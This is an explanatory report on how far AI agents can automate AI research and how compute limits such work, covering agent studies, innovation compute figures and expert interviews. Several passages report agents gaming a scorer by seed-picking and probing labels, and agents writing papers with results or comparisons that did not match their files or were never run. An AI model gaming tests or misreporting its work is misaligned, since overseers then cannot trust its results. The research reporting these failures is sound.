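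The standard was demanding because SDPO succeeded, and journals and conferences rarely publish projects that fail. Most human teams that set out to invent a training method with 3,000 chip-hours might also fall short. The test covers only one paper so far, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic got a much better result in April 2026 on a problem with faster feedback. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model trains only on labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people having to supervise future AI systems smarter than themselves. A strong model that just learns to copy the weaker model will also copy its mistakes.

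The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student model four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in an isolated environment. They posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

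Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000 for chips and language-model use.

The comparison favored the agents, who were free to invent new methods while the people tuned existing ones. Two people working around the clock for a week would also have put in only 336 hours. The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, and some used this to exploit the test. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best, and some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding problems, allowing the agents to adjust settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both, and the other worked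 only on mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. This method, which was different from the record one, had a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiments. It improved the larger model's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they implemented it badly, because they tried only the simplest way of getting the model to state a preference. One failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' discoveries are useless at scale. The agents had sped up the part of the work that used two-hour runs, but finding out whether the method was worth having still took an experiment on a large model.

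The small models probably also made some good methods look ineffective. Approaches that relied on reinforcement learning, or on showing the student examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the models were too weak. Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on stronger models.

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had a better human comparison. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is a useful check, but the gap in size between a typical experiment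 and a frontier model is much larger.

### What starting directions did

For the main weak-to-strong result, people gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine without assigned directions. Those agents soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

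This is a small example of Trammell's limit on parallel research, since extra agents add little when they all try the same thing. A short list of directions was enough to make the same nine agents more productive, without additional chips.

More detailed guidance did not help. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and progress was much worse. The ideas again clustered around a few themes, and many that sounded principled did not work. Agents committed to these ideas kept using compute on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed course. In the follow-up, starting agents from experienced researchers' ideas did not help either.

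The directions may therefore have helped by spreading the agents out rather than through any insight they contained. If so, a simple program could assign the directions, and a developer would not need people for this step.

### Whether more compute would have helped

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that compute was not the limit for their agents. They used a test called ResearchArena on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5). Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, choosing the idea, running the experiments and revising the draft. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

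The most common flaw in the papers was too little experimental evidence, such as results from one small dataset, or from a single run where results vary by chance. About half of the papers had this problem, and it was more common on topics that needed a graphics chip (56% of papers) than on those that did not (40%). Taken alone, these findings suggest a shortage of compute.

To test whether faster chips would help, Zhang and colleagues repeated the eight GPU-heavy topics with Codex, using H100s instead of an older, slower chip. The papers' average score from AI reviewers, who could also inspect the code and logs, fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limiting factor.

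The rerun is too weak to support that conclusion. With only 24 papers on each set of chips, the drop of 0.25 could easily be chance, and a modest benefit could have gone undetected. How much extra compute Codex had is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues mention one H100 in their setup and eight in their results, with a budget "matched" to the earlier runs. Codex was also the agent least likely to use extra compute, because it planned only 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often presented its papers as pilot studies.

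Kimi Code's behavior is better evidence for their view. It included too little experimental evidence in 82% of its papers, yet it finished in 4.1 hours on average, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code, and left some of its compute budget unused. In 77% of its papers, the reported results or methods did not match the files it had produced, and some papers included comparisons it had never run.

Other agents do benefit from more compute, once people have improved the process around them. Research agents on machine-learning competitions often stop improving within 24 hours. *AIRA_2* changed how its system evaluates candidate programs, which raised its scores at 24 hours and let it keep improving with more compute after that. Perhaps compute limits an agent only when its process is good enough to use more of it. If so, a finding that compute was not the limit may mean only that the agent was not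 yet very good, and better agents could still be limited by compute.

Larger tests could show where that happens. OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark project, plans tasks that use up to about 20,000 H100-hours per run, roughly seven times the InnovationEval budget. In one task, agents would train models at a series of sizes up to 2.5 billion weights.

### Judgment about what to test

People can also supply the research question and leave the rest to an agent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the questions from two unpublished conference submissions, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made little progress on either question. The people who wrote the submissions judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

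These judges had written their own papers on the same questions, which may have made them strict, but the agents' mistakes were obvious. The agents misjudged what was publishable, responded unimaginatively when the research design had problems, and were slow to abandon dead ends. They also kept poor track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. A second model in a different setup failed in the same ways.

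Epoch AI saw related problems when it tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models by the standards for human employees on tasks such as planning research projects. The models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

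In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models, and none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

This is a problem for the view that abundant labor would reorganize research. Redrafting a research plan two or three times takes some model time but no experiment compute, so abundant labor should make it common. These models could have redrafted their plans but mostly did not. An agent that rates its own first plan above a better one also has little reason to keep looking for alternatives.

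The weakness may not last. In October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the grading criteria. Three weeks later Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65%. Epoch AI's work consists mostly of studying AI rather than building it, so a model could be better or worse at inventing training methods than at these tasks.

### Why the results differ

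The tests held agents to very different standards:

| Test | What the agents had to match | Result | Apparent main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval (Owen and Bye) | A successful new training method | 15% of its gain | Ideas, then execution |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (Wen and colleagues) | Four older methods, tuned for a week | PGR of 0.97 against 0.23 | Variety of ideas, then transfer to a large model |
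| ResearchArena (Zhang and colleagues) | Papers at leading conferences | 0 of 117 good enough | Design and execution of experiments |
| Two unpublished submissions | The standards of the original authors | Both papers rejected | Judgment |
| Epoch AI's own work (Hong) | Work by employees | No task up to standard | Judgment and revision |

The weak-to-strong agents succeeded partly because they faced the lowest human standard, but feedback probably mattered more. Claude Opus 4.6 took part in both that study and ResearchArena. In the weak-to-strong study, where it could get a score on demand and runs took two hours, it found methods that the human researchers had not. In ResearchArena, where it had to decide what counted as a good result, its papers fell short, and in 31% of them the text did not match the underlying files. ResearchArena's budget was also far smaller, at about $9 per paper.

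The InnovationEval agents also had a score, so a score is not enough by itself. They were trying to improve on a strong baseline, where real gains are small and easily confused with noise. The weak-to-strong agents started from methods that recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a good idea produced a large and obvious improvement.

The agents did not clearly fail for lack of compute in any of these tests. Better agents might still run short of it, because the experiments were small and nobody asked the agents to show that a method works near the frontier. The best of these results did not hold up in the one attempt at production scale, by Wen and colleagues. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a set of 140 tasks, partly fills this gap by requiring an improvement to work across several settings and scales.

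### Agents that choose their own way of working

The most direct evidence on redesigning the research process comes from the development of Anthropic's agents. Wen and colleagues first had the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps: propose an idea, plan, write the code, run a quick check for errors, train the model in full and analyze the result. Agents with no prescribed steps did better. Under the fixed sequence, an agent went on to full training even when its idea depended on an untested assumption. An agent that could choose its own steps first tested the assumption with a quick experiment that took little compute, and trained the model in full only if the assumption held.

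This is what the redesign view predicts. Suppose a full run takes two hours, a quick test takes ten minutes, and the quick test correctly rules out 70% of ideas. Testing ten ideas in full takes 20 hours. Testing all ten quickly and then running the remaining three in full takes about 7.7 hours. The agent did not need to be told to work this way.

The agents also needed fewer experiments because they read the records of failed ones. A search program that uses only the final score may abandon an approach because one run went badly. An agent that reads the training log can see that the updates grew out of control, fix the learning rate and try again. Agents also made better use of one another's findings when they could browse copies of them all than when they had to search a database by keyword.

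Wen and colleagues say they saw these patterns across many development runs but did not confirm them at full scale. A good human researcher would also make these changes. Researchers ordinarily run a small test of an assumption before relying on it, so an agent that does this has caught up with skilled people but has not yet found a way of doing research that people lacked the labor to try.

Finding such a way of organizing research would be harder than finding a training method, because the feedback is slower. An agent learns within two hours whether a training method raised the PGR. To learn whether one way of organizing research beats another, it has to complete several projects each way and compare the results. One such project, on weak-to-strong supervision, took nine agents five days. Automated researchers could run many of these comparisons at once on small models, but nobody has tested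 whether the way that works best there would also work best when each experiment takes weeks.

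## How much compute past advances needed and who made them

University researchers do AI research with a lot of labor and very few chips. If they have still made much of the field's progress, automated researchers at a company with a fixed stock of chips might do the same, but faster.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, worked out how much compute past advances took. He listed 36 innovations used in the main training phase of Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each one, he added up the arithmetic operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and recorded the hardware's capacity, meaning how many operations per second the chips could perform. The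 table gives some examples, with capacity expressed as an equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Innovation | Year | Made at | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into fragments) | 2015 | A university | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| AdamW | 2017 | A university | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| PTD-P (splits training across many chips) | 2021 | Nvidia | Negligible | 480 |
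| FlashAttention | 2022 | A university | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Meta | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with the roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. Even multi-token prediction, which needed the most compute, used only about 1% of the roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations it took to train the largest Llama 3 model.

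Barnett concludes that limits on compute would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But losing half of the innovations would matter, because their gains multiply. If 36 equally useful innovations made training 10,000 times as efficient, 18 of them would make it only 100 times as efficient, and progress would have been half as fast.

Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations behind each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year. Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold, much faster than the roughly 1.3-fold annual gain in chip performance per dollar. But the compute in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Relative to those runs, the experiments behind a typical innovation therefore shrank by 37–49% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every advance needs near-frontier experiments.

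The newest innovations are less encouraging. In Barnett's table, 13 of the 15 from before 2022 fit within GPT-2's compute, as do 8 of the 13 from 2022 and 2023, but none of the 8 from 2024. New ideas may now need more compute, or researchers may use more because they have more. Barnett's sample also favors developers' own work among the 2024 ideas, because an idea from 2024 could appear in a model released that year only if the developer adopted it within months. DeepSeek and Meta made seven of the eight innovations from 2024. If Barnett's trends continue, the median innovation that needs training runs will take 10²⁴ operations in 2028, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

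### What universities can run

Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four A100s, the most common chips in academic papers, perform about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in a month at 40% of their peak speed, which is twice what FlashAttention needed. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention would have taken the same four chips ten years.

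The gap in computing power between companies and universities has been growing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year from 2019 to early 2025, compared with 1.9 times for the leading government and academic ones. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* reports that in the same week of 2024, Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s and Meta announced one of 350,000. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and universities produced one on their own.

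Academics can still be influential without many chips. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their chips, the 20% with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the total capacity each year but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank within its topic. About 95% of the papers used less hardware than eight H100s. However, citations mostly measure influence on other researchers, many of whom have few chips themselves.

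Universities account for a much smaller share of the innovations that developers adopt than of published papers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected conference papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. About three quarters had a senior author at a university. But universities produced only 3 of the 21 innovations that Barnett dates to those years, and 7 of the 36 on his whole list.

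This seems to weaken the case that plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute. But access to chips only partly explains the companies' share of the innovations. At least seven of the company innovations, including the Transformer, needed no more operations than GPT-2 and no more hardware than eight H100s. A well-equipped university lab could have run those experiments. Company researchers also know which problems are holding up large training runs, and they can get their own ideas into the next model. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's.

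Credit for these advances is also assigned roughly. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had made most of the innovations it identified in the ten largest documented language models. It counts layer normalization as Google's, although two of the three people who introduced it were at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both Google and the university.

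### FlashAttention, DPO and Muon

For a text of *L* words, a Transformer's attention step produces a table of *L* × *L* scores, one for each pair of words. Standard software used to write this table to the chip's main memory and read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford split the work into blocks small enough for the chip's much faster on-chip memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives the resulting traffic to main memory as proportional to

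L² × d² ÷ M

where *d* is the number of values that represent each word in one part of the attention step, and *M* is how many values fit in the fast memory. With *d* at 64 and *M* at 50,000, d² ÷ M is about 0.08, so the traffic is about a twelfth of *L*², leaving aside constant factors. Attention ran two to three times as fast and gave the same answer.

Confirming this did not require a large training run. A developer can run the old and new software on the same text, check that the outputs match, and time both. Methods that can be tested this way are promising for automated researchers because a developer can learn most of what they want to know from one short test.

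Direct preference optimization (DPO), also from Stanford, shows how outsiders rely on models that others have trained. Developers used to train chatbots on human preferences in two stages. They first trained a separate model to predict which replies people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce replies that scored well. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues replaced both stages with ordinary training on pairs of replies, using the loss

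−log σ(β × [log(p_new(A) ÷ p_old(A)) − log(p_new(B) ÷ p_old(B))])

People preferred reply A to reply B. The chatbot gave each reply probability p_old before this training and gives it p_new now. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in these probabilities. The loss starts at 0.69. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.53 when A becomes 20 times as likely as before and B becomes half as likely.

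The largest models in the DPO experiments had about 6 billion weights. Training one with DPO on 100 million word fragments takes around 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than byte-pair encoding took in 2015. But one of the starting models was GPT-J, which EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had already trained with about 3,000 times as much compute. Meta later used DPO on Llama 3, including the largest version, which has 405 billion weights. This showed that DPO works at that size, but not that it beats reinforcement learning there.

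Of the three, Muon took the most compute to confirm. Keller Jordan and others developed it in 2024 through the NanoGPT speedrun, where a run then took at most about 10¹⁹ operations. *MuonAll* (2025) describes the larger test, in which Moonshot added weight decay, adjusted the size of Muon's updates, and trained a mixture-of-experts model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion word fragments. Moonlight has 16 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them at a time, so its training took about 10²³ operations, at least 10,000 times as many as one speedrun run.

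*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a finding by Moonshot's team that Muon was twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, and notes that the frontier-scale DeepSeek-V4 uses a version of Muon. Independent comparisons found smaller gains, of 1.1 to 1.4 times, on models with about a billion weights.

Muon still had engineering problems after Moonlight. *Dion* (2025) estimated that using Muon to train the largest Llama 3 model would, in theory, add only 0.5% to the arithmetic. But the version available then repeated so much work on different chips that one group of weights would have taken about 24 seconds per update, or nine months over the run's million updates. Better software could divide the work among the chips, though they would have to communicate more. Automated researchers could write that software without waiting for a training run.

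Automated researchers would still need tests like Moonlight. One Llama 3 run used as much compute as about 370 such tests, so a leading developer could confirm many ideas at that size, though far fewer than a large population of automated researchers might propose.

### DeepSeek's work with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the best-known example of innovation under compute limits. US export rules kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies, so DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. That widely quoted figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

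Much of DeepSeek's work reduces the computing or memory that models need. As a chatbot writes, it stores information about each earlier word to avoid recomputing it. Multi-head latent attention compresses this information into a shorter list of numbers. DeepSeek reported that V2, the first model to use this method, needed 93% less memory to store the information than the company's previous large model. V2's mixture-of-experts design also reduces the computing needed for each word.

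DeepSeek used large experiments to develop these methods, however. The five DeepSeek innovations in Barnett's table took a combined 5.4 × 10²³ operations, about 270 times GPT-2's training compute and roughly a sixth of V3's. DeepSeek's tests of predicting several words at once took about 5% as much compute as V3's training run. Its example therefore supports the view that a company short of chips can make large efficiency gains, but offers little evidence that it can do so without near-frontier experiments.

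It is also unclear how much the chip shortage contributed to DeepSeek's success, since a talented team might have found the same methods with more compute. Barnett thinks strict limits would push researchers toward smaller experiments, earlier stopping and innovations that need less compute. His data come from a period when leading developers had plenty of compute, so they cannot be used to tell how far researchers would adapt to such limits.

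### Advances that came from large experiments

Some of the most useful results were about scale itself. DeepMind's Chinchilla team trained hundreds of models, using about 10²³ operations, to find out how to divide compute between model size and data. PTD-P, a method for training across many chips, took hardly any operations, but its developers needed the equivalent of 480 H100s at once. A company that already owns a large cluster can use it for an afternoon to test such a method, but a university usually can't get that many chips at once.

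Barnett's figures only partly support Josephson's argument that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute. Gundlach and colleagues credit two changes with most past efficiency gains. One of them, Chinchilla, took a lot of compute, but Google developed the other, the Transformer, on one machine with eight chips. A leading developer could now repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper about a million times with the compute used for one Llama 3 run.

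Josephson has a better case if compute should be measured relative to other models of the time. The largest Transformer in the 2017 paper took about as much training compute as one of Google's leading translation systems, which put it close to the frontier for language models. If important ideas always appear near the frontier of their day, easy access to the amount of compute used at past frontiers does not help much. But a large search at small scale could still find many important ideas that people missed if such ideas appear at whatever scale people happen to be searching.

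*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of performance differences between frontier models to training compute. Better techniques matter more below the frontier, where they greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. This is evidence that leading developers have mostly advanced by using more chips. But the paper compares models that people developed, so it cannot show how fast techniques would improve with a thousand times the labor.

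### The ideas that left no record

Most proposed improvements never reach a leading model. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google reimplemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. These ideas failed on small models, before anyone scaled them up. Other ideas fail later, or lose most of their benefit as models grow.

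Combining two of the samples above gives a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Hao and colleagues' collection includes about 800 papers on the main training phase from 2022 to 2024, and Barnett lists 21 innovations from those years, or about one for every 40 papers. Some of the other papers may contain good ideas that developers have not adopted yet, and others were not meant to improve a frontier model.

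Suppose each innovation does require 40 attempts of equal compute. If an attempt takes 10²¹ operations, each success takes 4 × 10²², about 0.1% of a Llama 3 run. If an attempt takes 1.5 × 10²³ operations, as DeepSeek's recent ones did, each success takes about 16% of a Llama 3 run. Failures therefore use little compute when experiments are small but a lot when they are large, unless researchers can reject most ideas early.

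Even successful papers often understate the compute that went into them. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, and in 46% of cases the authors had used more chips than the paper reported. Some papers left out experiments. Barnett's totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because they could have used it more carefully.

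According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Barnett could study only open models, so his list leaves out any innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. Those innovations may have taken much more compute, because these companies run the largest experiments, but outsiders can't check. His list also leaves out post-training methods, such as DPO, which may take less compute to develop.

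Finally, universities and companies build on each other's work. About 85% of the papers Hao and colleagues studied were about running finished models or training them further, often models such as Llama that a company had already paid to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that large AI companies also get ideas from universities by following the academic literature and hiring university researchers. Automated researchers inside a leading company would have its newest models to build on, along with its records of failed experiments, which university researchers rarely see.

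## What researchers would do with plentiful labor and scarce compute

University research shows what people do with few chips, but nobody has yet run an AI company with hundreds of times today's labor. Several groups have therefore asked AI researchers to imagine one. Their answers are guesses, but they know from daily work which steps they have to wait for.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labor

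Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the cognitive labor. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and running the copies would use none of it.

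The interviewers began with a real project that had lasted at least a month, and asked how long it would take in this scenario and what would stop it from going faster. They then asked how soon the company would make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. Finally, they went through possible ways around a compute shortage, such as eliminating bugs and running smaller experiments.

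Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labor would not speed up research enormously. Forethought summarizes the guesses about overall progress as 2 to 20 times today's pace, but the individual answers varied slightly more. The table lists the individual answers as multiples of today's speed. Its last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

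| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress | No bugs | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11 | 20 | 2–5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | Very large |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.15–1.2 |

The last column is the most relevant to the dispute about redesign, and the five gave answers for it that differ by a factor of almost ten. They also disagreed about how much designing better experiments would help. One thought competent researchers already make close to the best possible choices, because noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that automated researchers might pick more of those.

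Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in less than four months, but ten years of progress in three or four years. This implies that after the initial burst, research would slow to about two to two and a half times today's speed. Researcher 5 expected research to speed up over time, with the first three years of progress taking one year and the next seven taking a year at most.

These numbers deserve limited weight. Researcher 3's estimates for fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources multiply to at least 400, but the same researcher's overall guess was 20. Some of those gains overlap, but the gap also suggests that it is hard to turn intuitions about the work into an overall estimate. Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' networks and thinks they are most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

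### Asking about less compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked how researchers would cope with less compute today, which researchers can picture more easily than a workforce of digital copies. The question is relevant because if everyone at a company thinks 30 times as fast, each person has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of thinking.

In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would slow them to 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute, and estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers working at 30 times the speed, but making 22% as much progress per hour of thinking, would do research about seven times as fast. Extrapolating from the poll's median would give about 14 times, so the adjustment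 roughly halves the estimated speedup. The poll question also did not specify whether the researchers could switch to projects that need fewer chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached a factor of 26 after adding more copies and raising the copies' skill to that of the best human researcher. A separate calculation from Forethought's interviews gave 24. They found the agreement surprising, but both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for the improvement in skill.

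### Larger groups of experts

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about their daily work and what AI might take over. Two expected AI agents to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments within five years, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic. All eight expected automation to reach coding and debugging first, and forming hypotheses and interpreting results later. On coding, the optimists' prediction came true sooner than they expected. AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

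*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, including 11 current or former researchers at leading AI companies and 9 academics. Of the 25, 11 mentioned compute as a possible limit and 5 mentioned data. Those who mentioned compute disagreed about whether it was an engineering problem that more chips would solve or a physical barrier to explosive growth. The interviews were open conversations, so the 14 who didn't mention compute may still have thought it important. Fifteen people distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is also the step that uses the most experiments.

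Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have better information about current systems, but they work for firms that are betting on this outcome.

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together experts from companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did not agree on whether progress would accelerate or level off. The participants pictured research in different ways. In one picture, AI takes over more and more tasks until no bottlenecks remain. In another, the tasks AI cannot do limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. In a third, which the report calls the "expanding pie", people keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI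 cannot yet do.

Toner and colleagues also found that new evidence might not settle the argument, because people who expect fast progress can treat a bottleneck as a temporary flaw in the tools, while those who expect slow progress can say that AI has automated only the easy tasks.

Forecasters have been more cautious than Forethought's interviewees. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, how likely progress was to more than triple in speed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That assumption implies much less labor than a 900-fold increase, so the two sets of answers may be compatible.

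### The slow-corporations thought experiment

A thought experiment from 2025 approaches the question by taking labor away. It compares three imaginary companies, each with the same total compute of 10 million chip-years:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company | Typical mix at a leading company | World's 100 best |
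| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp stands for a real company with 10 million chips whose automated researchers think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp stands for the same company with staff who think 50 times more slowly.

The argument's proposer guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about five weeks, a tenth of its available time, to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also speed up research at least tenfold, and the proposer's best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

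The CES formula provides one explanation. Leaving quality aside, SlowCorp has about 1/250 of NormalCorp's labor, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, SlowCorp would be 57 times slower than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp only five times faster. As with the slow aliens in the debate over Davidson's article, this explanation holds only if today's labor is near the point where more of it stops helping.

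One reply is that SlowCorp would fail because today's methods do not suit it. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and an ordinary large training run takes longer than the week it has. A company that had always worked this way would have developed training runs that finish in a day and would have automated its searches for good settings long ago. Such a company might not be far behind NormalCorp, which weakens the case for a large speedup. However, the reply depends on research methods adapting to the available mix of labor and compute, as Jones suggested production methods do in general. If so, AutomatedCorp would also do better after adapting than with today's methods.

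Another problem is that AutomatedCorp has more time. In its 50 years, it could train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. The real company would have to do the same training in five weeks on 2.5 million chips, and many runs cannot use that many chips efficiently. The proposer tells readers to ignore this advantage, but that is hard when the dispute is largely about waiting for experiments.

Duplicated work could also reduce the speedup. One commenter suggested that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and thought the speedup was more likely to be tenfold than twentyfold. The proposer replied that even if 50 times as many workers were only five times as useful, they would still think 50 times as fast.

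### When cheap labor changes the best choice

All these estimates depend partly on what the extra researchers work on. A compute-light direction is a line of research that needs little compute relative to labor. Human researchers may neglect such directions because their time is expensive.

Suppose a developer can choose between two research directions. Direction A takes 1,000 chip-hours and 20 hours of labor to make a model 3% more efficient. Direction B takes 10 chip-hours and 200 hours of labor for a 1% gain. A chip-hour costs $2, and an hour of labor costs either $100 or $1.

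| | Cost with labor at $100 | Gain per $1,000 | Cost with labor at $1 | Gain per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | $4,000 | 0.75% | $2,020 | 1.5% |
| Direction B | $20,020 | 0.05% | $220 | 4.5% |

A gives 15 times as much improvement per dollar as B when labor is expensive, but B gives three times as much as A when labor is cheap. The two are equal when labor costs about $3.34 an hour, so in this example labor has to become 30 times cheaper before the developer should switch from A to B. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would put labor into B until the good ideas ran out and use the remaining chips for A.

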